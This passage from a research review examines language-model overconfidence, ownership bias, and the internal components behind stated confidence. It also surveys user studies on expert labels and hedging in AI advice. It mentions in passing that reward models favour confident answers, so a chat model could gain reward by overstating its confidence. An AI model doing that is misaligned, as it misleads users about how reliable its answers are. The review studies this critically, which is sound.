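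Training of this kind should produce plain statements more than emphatic ones, and nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families behaved roughly this way. When they answered exam questions under an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of their answers expressed certainty or doubt. Under 48 other prompts, most of which asked for such expressions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Even the answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt.

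Leaving out hedges may be enough to make an answer sound certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a question and only the opening words of a reply, then asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The participants chose to rely on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

Reward models also give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested this by attaching either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when people had originally rejected the answer. This is stronger evidence than a count of hedges because only the stated confidence changes. A chat model trained with such reward models could get more reward by raising its confidence score on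 every answer, without getting any more of them right.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 13.1 points, with confidence measured from the probabilities of the answer letters. The training included more than learning from preferences, so the comparison can't show which part increased the calibration error.

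Preference training could explain a persona's effect if it taught models to be more assertive in expert roles than elsewhere. That might happen if raters penalised hedging more in answers from a "doctor", but none of these three papers tested for it.

### Confidence in answers that appear as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. They took each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn and showed it either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The model then rated how likely the option was to be right. An option received more confidence when it appeared as the model's reply, whichever way they measured confidence:

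| Measure of confidence | Six open-weight models, average increase | GPT-5.2, increase |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The paper's abstract puts this "ownership bias" at up to 26%, but that is about the average increase on the verbal scale, and one model's increase on that scale reached 46 points. Some models hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B raised its stated percentage by 1.5 points, but Qwen3 30B raised its by 35. The average increases were mostly smaller, between 8 and 20 points, on mathematics problems and on questions about common misconceptions.

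Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Attributing the options to the user therefore removed only part of the overconfidence.

The design has two weaknesses. First, three of every four options were wrong, so anything that raised confidence in all of them was bound to make calibration worse. The effect could be smaller for answers that a model has actually chosen, which are right more often. Second, the prompts differed in wording as well as in the apparent author, with the model rating "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

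Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. But part of the preference may come from the answer's content. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) presented every answer in the model's own turn without saying who had written it. On questions the model had got wrong, it still gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer.

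One way to correct for the bias is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the measure, without further training. Users can try it by pasting an answer into a new chat.

In a persona experiment, the model rates its own answers both with and without the persona, so ownership bias, its tendency to favor its own answers, affects both ratings. This bias could explain a difference in confidence only if the persona made it larger, perhaps because the model then treated "your answer" as an expert's answer. Testing this would take four conditions, with the answer in either the user's or the assistant's turn, each with and without the persona.

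### The components that raise the confidence figure

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the internal parts that raise stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the right one, changed nothing else and had the model rate it again.

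Instead of relying on the number the model wrote, they measured how strongly it leaned towards high numbers just before writing. A model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, and their measure compares the average scores of two sets of numbers:

$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score for the first piece of the number $c$, $H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and $L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A higher $S$ means a stronger lean towards high confidence. Changes in $S$ correlated with changes in the written figure, at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

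They then selected the cases in which the right answer made $S$ fall sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the truth. For these cases they estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference, and checked the estimates by removing connections. Removing the 3,000 most important ones, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $S$. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the top ten were the same for three sets of questions.

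To see whether these components cause overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues changed their output while the model was rating its answer. They calculated the average difference $v$ between a component's output after the model's own wrong answer and its output after the replacement. They then subtracted part of that difference from the component's normal output $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

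The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure facts, changing the top ten components cut Llama's expected calibration error from 57 to 2 points at $\alpha = 0.6$, and Qwen's from 49 to 11 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Stronger changes raised Qwen's error again. On MMLU the error fell less, from 28 to 19 points for Qwen and from 17 to 7 for Llama.

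The intervention came after the model had given its answers, so it could not affect accuracy. It shows that stated confidence can change while accuracy stays the same, although it lowered confidence and the concern about personas is that they raise it. The lower calibration error doesn't show that the corrected confidence figures are good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

A further test with Qwen asked whether the components respond to the truth of an answer or only to its being replaced. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation. The model had said "architect", and Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement:

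| Replacement | Example | Average change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer reduced its lean towards high confidence by about the same amount whether the replacement was right, wrong or absurd. Much the same components were responsible each time, with seven to ten of the original top ten remaining in the top ten. They seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave. This resembles the ownership bias, except that here every answer appeared in the model's own turn. Only about three of the ten were also among the top ten for retrieving the fact.

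Zhao and colleagues' finding of insensitivity to the truth applies to one group of components, in cases chosen because the right answer had lowered confidence. When they separately analysed the cases in which the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The finding therefore doesn't show that these models' confidence ignores the truth. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones, and the largest they checked had 7 billion parameters.

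### Difficulty and the choice of measurement

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on the questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state its confidence that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used American life tables for the true probability.

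At 1 year, the hardest version, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, the easiest, they stated 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. This overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect, and Moore and Healy's quiz-takers also showed it. It arises because confidence responds too little to difficulty. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 12 models, all of which were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones.

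The reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than the chat models' did. Average scores were similar, at 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, but average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. Results from older chat models may therefore exaggerate how overconfident newer reasoning models are.

The hard-easy effect matters for personas because assigning a role can lower a model's accuracy, as Hu and colleagues found in small models. If accuracy falls and stated confidence doesn't fall with it, the model becomes more overconfident even though its confidence never rose. A rise in confidence would also widen the gap between the two, so a persona experiment has to report both accuracy and confidence.

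A persona also changes the text that comes before the answer, and that alone can move some measures of confidence. Kim and Kang compared the confidence that five open models stated in their answers with the probability the models assigned to the words of those answers. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt used to calculate the probability. The average probability of the same answers rose from 15% after a bare question to 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. Changing the prompt moved the difference in calibration error between the two kinds of confidence by an average of 29 points, compared with an original average difference of 30. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed which kind looked better calibrated.

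Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and adding a persona also changes the instruction. Researchers who measure confidence from word probabilities could therefore find a persona effect that another instruction would also have produced. Adding a role with no relevant expertise, such as "You are a gardener", would help show whether expertise made the difference.

A model's stated confidence can depend on an answer's wording as well as its correctness. When Kim and Kang supplied answers to rate, the models gave the right answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On one set of questions, replacing one accepted form of the right answer with another raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice that difference. So if a persona leads a model to word the same answer differently, for instance with a technical term, that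 alone may change its stated confidence.

### An experiment that would link a persona to these components

The method of Zhao and colleagues could show whether an expert persona changes a model's stated confidence through the components they found. A model would first answer a set of medical questions without any role. The experimenters would keep those answers fixed and ask how confident the model is in them with no role, as a cardiologist and as a gardener. Accuracy would be identical in all three conditions, so only stated confidence could differ. The experimenters would need to word the request for confidence in several ways, because rephrasing it changed up to four of the top ten components in Qwen.

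If the model's confidence was higher as a cardiologist than in the other two conditions, the experimenters would run it as a cardiologist again, but replace the output of the ten components with their output from the run without a role. If the extra confidence disappears, the persona must be acting through those components. Otherwise, it must be raising confidence some other way. The experimenters would also put the components' output from the cardiologist run into the run without a role, to test whether the components are enough to raise confidence by themselves. Repeating the test with the answers in the user's message would show whether the effect depends on the model rating an answer as its own.

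## Experiments that tell users the adviser is an expert

In most experiments on expert labels, people see the same advice with the adviser labelled differently, then say how credible it seems and whether they would follow it.

### An AI nurse, a human nurse and ChatGPT

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared a specialist AI with a general-purpose one and a human professional. The researchers recruited 1,502 adults in the United States in July 2025, a month after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze eggs to preserve fertility.

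Each participant read advice from the same adviser in all three conversations. For about a third of them, the adviser was Nurse Dobson, a licensed registered nurse who replied through an online patient portal. For another third, it was an "AI nurse", a system custom-trained on medical data to simulate a health professional. For the rest, it was ChatGPT, which the experimenters described as a general-purpose system that can discuss health but isn't built for clinical use.

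| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| The person should take the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the conversations about diet and chest discomfort. The human nurse scored higher than both AI systems on every measure. The AI nurse and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any measure (P = .68 for credibility and .89 for taking the advice), and the AI nurse's averages were slightly lower.

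This null result is fairly precise. Going by the standard errors in the paper, the AI nurse's true advantage in credibility probably lies between −0.2 and +0.1 points. The specialist label might therefore have added 0.1 points at most, while being a human nurse added about 0.4.

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice. Half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and ChatGPT. The gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48) than for diet (0.20).

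This part of the experiment comes closest to testing deference. If a label made people accept advice without judging its content, surprising advice would lose less credibility when it came from a nurse, but the loss was about the same for all three advisers. People found advice from the human nurse more credible whether or not it was surprising, but even then they were no less particular about its content.

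The experiment can't show whether any label leads people to follow wrong advice, because none of the advice was clearly wrong. The participants also judged what a fictional person should do, and someone with real chest pain may judge differently. The survey ended for anyone who misidentified the adviser, and Landrum and colleagues deleted those responses, so the results describe only people who had noticed the label. Some users of a real product wouldn't notice it, so the label's average effect would probably be even smaller.

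### People who distrust doctors

Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical participants tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18), but scepticism was not significantly correlated with ratings of ChatGPT's competence (r = −0.04).

People can therefore rate the two advisers differently even when the average ratings are equal. The paper's regression coefficients imply that someone one standard deviation more sceptical than average would rate the AI nurse about 0.17 standard deviations more competent than ChatGPT, while someone one standard deviation less sceptical than average would rate it about 0.25 lower. A specialist title might attract more sceptical people and put off less sceptical ones.

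Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems medically knowledgeable without belonging to the medical establishment, which is plausible. They also suggest that sceptics may see AI as more impartial than clinicians. The egg-freezing conversation gives this second explanation little support, because participants did not think the AI systems' advice was less politically biased than the nurse's.

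The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in competence ratings. It is also about how competent the adviser seemed, and the paper doesn't report whether sceptics were more willing to take the AI nurse's advice. According to the abstract, sceptics also rated the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) was not statistically significant.

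### Style and label in financial advice

Landrum and colleagues changed the adviser's name but kept the wording the same. Real experts also write differently from chatbots. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha varied the writing style and the label separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), and analysed the same experiment at greater length in *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026).

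The researchers prepared advice on eight financial decisions, such as paying off credit-card debt and holding too much of one company's stock. ChatGPT wrote a neutral, analytical version, which the researchers rewrote by hand in the measured style of a financial planner and again in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 American adults read four pieces of advice and rated them on ten scales from 1 to 7. Of these adults, 100 saw a true label above the advice ("AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" or "Online Community Forum"), 93 saw a false one, and 92 saw no label.

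The style mattered on its own. The planner's style was rated better than the AI style on nine of the ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. It was also rated better on eight scales among people who saw no label and so couldn't have been responding to a title. Their largest difference, 0.60, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate style, because independent readers thought that some versions in five of the eight sets, mostly the forum versions, contained additional information that might matter.

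The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, people rated the same AI-style text with a label than without one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Rating of the AI-style text | True label (AI assistant) | False label (planner or forum) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the person's situation | 0.40* | 0.42* |
| Overall quality | 0.31 | 0.42* |
| Knowledge of the source | 0.04 | 0.07 |
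| Would trust the advice | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Would be comfortable following it | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Kapadia and colleagues conclude that true labels made little difference and that false ones distorted people's judgement. But the true AI label raised the rating for fit almost as much as the false labels did. For quality, the difference between 0.31 and 0.42 is small, even though only the larger figure is significant. People may have preferred advice with a label to advice with no stated source. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, by a different Xu and colleagues, that is consistent with this explanation. In that experiment, people rated a social chatbot more favourably if an introduction presented it as an intelligent entity or as a machine than if there was no introduction.

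The false labels in the table include both the planner and the forum. When Kapadia and colleagues separated them, the AI-style text with the planner label scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than the unlabeled text for both fit and quality. This is the experiment's best evidence that an expert label can make people rate AI-written advice more highly. But only about half of the 93 people shown false labels saw that combination, and the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive. Ratings of the text in the planner's style changed little whichever label it had.

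In the longer analysis, which combines all three writing styles, the planner label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label, and ratings of the message (its readability, reasoning and fit) by 0.19. The forum label raised message ratings by nearly as much, 0.17, but this effect was not significant. *Trustworthy FinAInce* reports twelve comparisons between a label and no label. Only the two for the planner label were significant, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing twelve at once.

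The effect on perceived knowledge is also the least surprising. Someone who reads "Certified Financial Planner" and then agrees that the source appears knowledgeable about financial decisions may only be repeating the label. Trust and willingness to follow the advice matter more for deference, and neither rose significantly for the AI-style text, whether the labels were true or false. Both were statements of intention, since nobody in the experiment had money at stake.

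The planner label also describes a human professional, as the Nurse Dobson label did in the health experiment. The financial experiment had no equivalent of the AI nurse. A bank that put "Certified Financial Planner" above a chatbot's answers would mislead customers about whether a human wrote them. An accurate label such as "AI financial planner" might have a smaller effect or none, as the AI nurse label did.

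When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, readers rated the planner's style as both more readable and less likely to mislead than the AI style. When it was labelled as coming from a planner, the two styles differed mainly in readability. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically and that an expert label encourages deference. This would be worrying if it held up, but the experiment could not test it properly because all the advice made the same sound recommendation. A proper test would need some bad advice, so that less critical readers could make mistakes.

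### Expertise in a chatbot's visible thinking

A chatbot can also describe itself as an expert. Many chatbots now display a short "thinking" text before they answer, and Cox and colleagues put a claim of expertise in this text. Their 234 American participants described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and a chatbot running on GPT-4o offered a suggestion for each.

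One group first spent five seconds viewing a panel of the chatbot's "thinking", which said that it aimed to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. A second group saw thinking that promised empathy, and a third saw no thinking. The same prompt produced the suggestion for everyone.

| Average rating | Expert thinking | Empathetic thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 71.6 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
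| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.29 | 5.19 |

The expert statement raised "understanding and trust" by about 10 points over the no-thinking condition, a statistically significant difference. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the three groups (P = .14). This is odd if the claim of expertise raised trust, because such a claim should affect perceived competence first.

This result is less odd given that only one of the four items behind the score is about whether the participant trusted the chatbot. The other three are about whether it understood the participant's goals, needs and intentions. The expert statement usually restated the participant's problem, for example by mentioning "balancing relationships and managing feelings of guilt" to someone who felt guilty about neglecting their parents. A chatbot that does this will seem to have understood the problem, whether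 or not it has any expertise.

Comparing the expert group with the empathetic group would help to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of restating the problem, because the empathetic statements also restated it. The expert group scored about 6 points higher than the empathetic group, but Cox and colleagues report only the comparison with no thinking as significant. The experiment supports the claim that visible thinking framed as expertise raises this score, but it doesn't show how much the expertise contributed.

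Cox and colleagues used only open questions to ask participants how willing they were to follow the chatbot's suggestion. One participant wrote that the chatbot's "professional nature" made them more willing. Another was disappointed by a basic suggestion because the chatbot's thinking had led them to expect a strategic, personal one. People expect more of an answer when it comes with a claim of expertise, so a company that presents mediocre advice as expert may lose trust.

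### A chatbot called Dr. Kerry

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) studied how chatbots should correct mistakes. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then said something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of the participants read a correction on a web page, a third got it from Drew, and a third got it from another chatbot with a doctor's title, Dr. Kerry.

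The people who met Dr. Kerry rated its expertise at 5.59 out of 7 and Drew's at 4.72. Sen and Lee report no significance test for this difference, and the title is only one possible explanation. Dr. Kerry had just been right about something that Drew had got wrong, which would probably have made it look more expert than Drew even without the title.

The other groups suggest that the title added little. When Drew, a chatbot with no title, corrected its own mistake, participants gave it 5.52 for expertise, almost the same as Dr. Kerry, and 5.59 for trustworthiness, compared with Dr. Kerry's 5.29. Different groups of people gave these ratings, and a cleaner test would have had a chatbot called "Kerry", without the title, deliver the same correction as Dr. Kerry.

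Sen and Lee used the title "Dr." because earlier research had linked expert cues to larger changes in belief, but it made no clear difference in their experiment. Belief in the false statement fell by 3.00 points on a seven-point scale after Dr. Kerry's correction, 2.79 after Drew's and 2.61 after the web page (P = .64). The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the title because the groups were small. Each started with 40 people, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis included only 102 of the 120.

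### A health department's name on wrong advice

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) included wrong advice and asked participants whether they would follow it. The participants were 61 women employed as community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. They support mothers and newborns in their villages, often with limited training and little supervision.

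They saw mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots. One gave plain information under a picture of a robot. Another reported what most local health workers do, and a third told a story about a fellow health worker. The fourth showed the health department's emblem and began its answers with phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". This label relies on an institution's authority rather than a profession's, but it is still a cue to take the adviser seriously.

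Each woman judged four answers, some right and some wrong. Half of the questions had a clear answer in the official training, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. The other half were harder. One asked what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility and her family resists. The right answer was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one was to stop. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts when both kinds of question are combined:

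| Chatbot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most health workers do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| A fellow health worker's story | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The department's chatbot led to by far the fewest mistakes. The women said they would follow its wrong advice 9.1% of the time on clear questions and 7.1% on harder ones, compared with 55.6% and 53.3% for plain information. They followed its right advice at least as often as anyone else's, so they were not simply rejecting everything it told them. Overreliance was greatest with the fellow health worker, a label with no official authority.

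The women said in interviews that the official tone made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. One said she noticed a mistake only because the formal style slowed her down. Another explanation is that the label made the wrong answers easier to check. The women had learned the government's guidance in their training, so a false statement about "Health Department guidelines" contradicted something they might remember. A patient who reads a false statement from an "AI cardiologist" has no such training to check it against.

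The effect is large, but it is based on 25 wrong answers, and its cause is uncertain. The name, picture and wording changed together, so the label alone may not have been responsible. Individual questions were not evenly spread across the chatbots, and some mistakes may have been more obvious than others. Wadhwa and colleagues also report identical regression coefficients for the clear and the harder questions, so it is unclear whether they tested the two kinds separately.

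Even so, the study shows the risk of measuring only what people like. When the women chose between pairs of chatbots, they picked the one labelled as a fellow health worker's in 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the one labelled as the department's in 11 of 61. A company that chose its label by user preference would have picked the fellow health worker's, under which the women accepted 34 of 36 wrong answers.

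### Why the specialist label may have added nothing

The results so far are mixed. Labeling the adviser a human professional raised its credibility in the health experiment and its perceived knowledge in the financial one. The specialist AI label raised neither credibility nor willingness to follow the advice, and the department's label reduced overreliance. The AI nurse is the closest of these to what companies sell, so it matters why its title raised neither measure.

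Landrum and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that each participant saw only one adviser and had nothing to compare it with. Someone choosing between an "AI nurse" and a "general assistant" might well prefer the nurse for a medical question. But the people who read Nurse Dobson's advice had nothing to compare her with either, and they still rated it as more credible. Seeing one adviser at a time may hide a small effect of a label, but evidently not every effect.

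Participants rated ChatGPT's competence at 4.88 out of 7 and the human nurse's at 5.60, which left room for the AI nurse to score higher than ChatGPT if they believed special training brought it closer to a real nurse. This gap counts against another possible explanation, that people already consider general-purpose AI so competent in medicine that a specialist title adds little.

The third explanation, that ChatGPT benefits from being familiar, is harder to rule out. The experiment compared a famous product with an unknown one, so the specialist label may have helped the AI nurse about as much as its obscurity hurt it, which would have hidden the label's effect. Landrum and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving an unknown chatbot the same name in both conditions and calling it a nurse in only one. Until someone does this, their result shows that an unknown specialist is no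 more credible than ChatGPT, but not that specialist labels have no effect.

People may also respond to what a human title implies. A registered nurse has passed examinations and holds a licence that can be taken away, while an AI nurse has only its developer's description. This would explain why the human nurse and the human planner gained something from their titles. It also fits with older research on disclosure. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) cites work in which physicians who didn't know the source rated a language model's answers above those of other physicians. It contrasts this with research from several fields in which people have reservations about such content once they know that an AI produced it. If people mainly distinguish between humans and machines, calling an AI a nurse won't make them see it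 as they see a human nurse.

Yet labels and descriptions can change how people see a machine. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which text about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity shifted users' trust, although the AI gave the same information. Cox and colleagues cite work by Khadpe and colleagues in which metaphors suggesting more or less competence changed how people evaluated a chatbot and how willing they were to adopt it. A description of what a system can do may be more persuasive than a job title, although the AI nurse came with a description too.

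Finally, people may judge expertise mostly from the advice, which was the same for the AI nurse and ChatGPT. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants described a chatbot called Max as doctor-like because of its language and because it prescribed medicine. One mentioned its "big medicine name". They found another chatbot, Verity, less convincing because it offered the patient more options than they expected from a doctor. The financial experiment is consistent with this, since readers preferred the planner's style even though no label identified it.

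Of these explanations, the divide between human and machine and the weight people give to the advice itself account for the most results. They are compatible, and both predict that renaming a chatbot "AI lawyer" would raise its credibility less than making it write like a lawyer. However, none of these experiments tested a lawyer's title. People know less about what good legal advice looks like than about whether to go to hospital with chest pain, so they might give more weight to the title when the advice is legal.

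## Experiments that change how certain or authoritative an answer sounds

If people judge an adviser partly by how the advice sounds, changing a few words should change how much they believe it, even if the adviser has no expert title. According to *GPT has become financially literate* (Niszczota and Abbas, 2023), Price and Stone showed in 2004 that people may mistake a human adviser's confidence for competence, a tendency called the confidence heuristic. Niszczota and Abbas assume that users of language models have the same tendency, and therefore expect them to believe wrong answers that sound confident, but they did not test this.

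Theories of persuasion predict when a confident tone should sway readers most. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises two of the best known, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. In both, people who lack the motivation or ability to weigh a message's arguments rely instead on surface cues, such as the number of arguments, or on rules of thumb, such as that experts can be trusted. A pharmacist can check a confident but mistaken claim about a drug against what she knows, while most of her customers have little but its wording to judge it by.

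Niszczota and Abbas measured how much people rely on a model's advice when the advice is only a number. Participants worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a savings goal, saw the average answer from GPT-3.5 and could then revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.65, compared with 0.39 in a meta-analysis of earlier advice studies. It was 0.74 among people who thought they knew little about finance and 0.59 among those who thought they knew more.

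Before the savings problem, participants guessed how well the model would do on a test of financial knowledge. Those who expected a higher score did not give its advice more weight, so people don't always rely more on an adviser they see as more competent. This result fits poorly with the suspected chain from confidence to reliance.

### When users find out that a confident answer was wrong

The usual reply to the confidence heuristic is that advisers can lose credibility by sounding confident. A stockbroker who says "I'm certain" and turns out to be wrong has misjudged both the share price and how much he knew, while one who said "perhaps" has misjudged only the price. Clients who see the outcome therefore have reason to trust the stockbroker who claimed certainty less.

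Research on algorithms offers some support for this. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people tend to rely too much on algorithmic advice but can quickly come to distrust it when they notice errors. That work concerns errors in general and doesn't show that a confident system loses more trust than a cautious one. The persuasion theories also suggest that trust based on tone should be fragile, because they hold that attitudes based on surface cues change more easily than attitudes based on arguments.

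But this protects users only if they find out that an answer was wrong. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to rest a headache will usually get better whatever the cause, so they may not learn if the advice was wrong. Someone who follows bad tax advice may hear from the authorities years later, or never. With much of what people ask a chatbot acting as a doctor or lawyer, they would likewise discover an error late or not at all.

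If a model words its right and wrong answers alike, as Sadi and colleagues largely found for short factual questions, a user who finds an error learns that the model makes mistakes but can't tell from the wording which other answers to doubt.

### From "maybe" to "certain"

The largest effects of wording come from the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of a reply. A selection of the phrases shows the range:

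| Opening words | Would rely on the reply |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each of the 25 participants accounts for 4 percentage points, so most differences between neighbouring phrases mean little. The difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is larger, at 32 points, or eight people. A simple count of boosters could easily put both phrases in the same category and so miss a difference that matters to readers.

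These figures probably overstate how much wording matters in ordinary use. The participants saw no answer, so they could judge only by the model's apparent confidence. A real user also sees the answer, usually with reasons, and may know something about the subject.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in complete answers. They asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". One of these three groups saw answers that expressed no uncertainty. Another saw some answers with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and the last saw some with general hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

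The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Even so, people who saw first-person hedges gave more correct answers than people who saw none. They were also less confident in the system's answers and agreed with them less often. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained.

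It may seem odd that a hedge with no information in it can make people more accurate. The arithmetic of a yes-or-no question helps to explain it, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer is automatically right. Suppose the system is right on a share $a$ of the questions, and hedging lowers agreement with its right answers by $x$ percentage points and with its wrong answers by $y$ points. People's accuracy then changes by

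$$(1-a)\,y - a\,x$$

With invented figures of 5 points for $x$ and 20 for $y$, hedging raises accuracy by 7.5 points if the system is right half the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, hedging lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, because people have many more right answers to reject. Hedging would help with such a system only if $y$ were more than nine times $x$. The benefit in an experiment therefore depends on the share of wrong answers the experimenters include, and it may not carry over to a product that is usually right.

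The formula doesn't explain why hedges would put people off wrong answers more than right ones. Perhaps a hedge makes people think about whether the answer is plausible, and wrong answers seem plausible less often. Checking the sources could have the same effect, but participants in such a study of AI search rarely clicked on the links, according to a later paper by the same lead researcher.

The general hedges had similar but weaker effects, none statistically significant. In earlier marketing research by Oba and Berger, which Kim and colleagues cite, first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like". First-person wording may strengthen a message, making a recommendation more attractive and a doubt more off-putting. An adviser who says "I'm not sure" also admits to lacking knowledge, while "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows.

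The two wordings need to be compared directly, because a significant effect for one and a non-significant effect for the other do not prove that they differ. A difference would matter for expert personas, because a model told to answer as a cardiologist might well write "the evidence is mixed" or "symptoms vary between patients". These phrases are closer to the general kind of hedge, so the model could use plenty of cautious language without making its readers much more careful.

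Small changes in wording can also affect reliance. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people's reliance on a system named ShapeBot differed between "I think" and "ShapeBot thinks", and between "ShapeBot thinks" and "ShapeBot knows". Microsoft now includes first-person uncertainty among the examples in its design guidance, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

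### What models know and what people think they know

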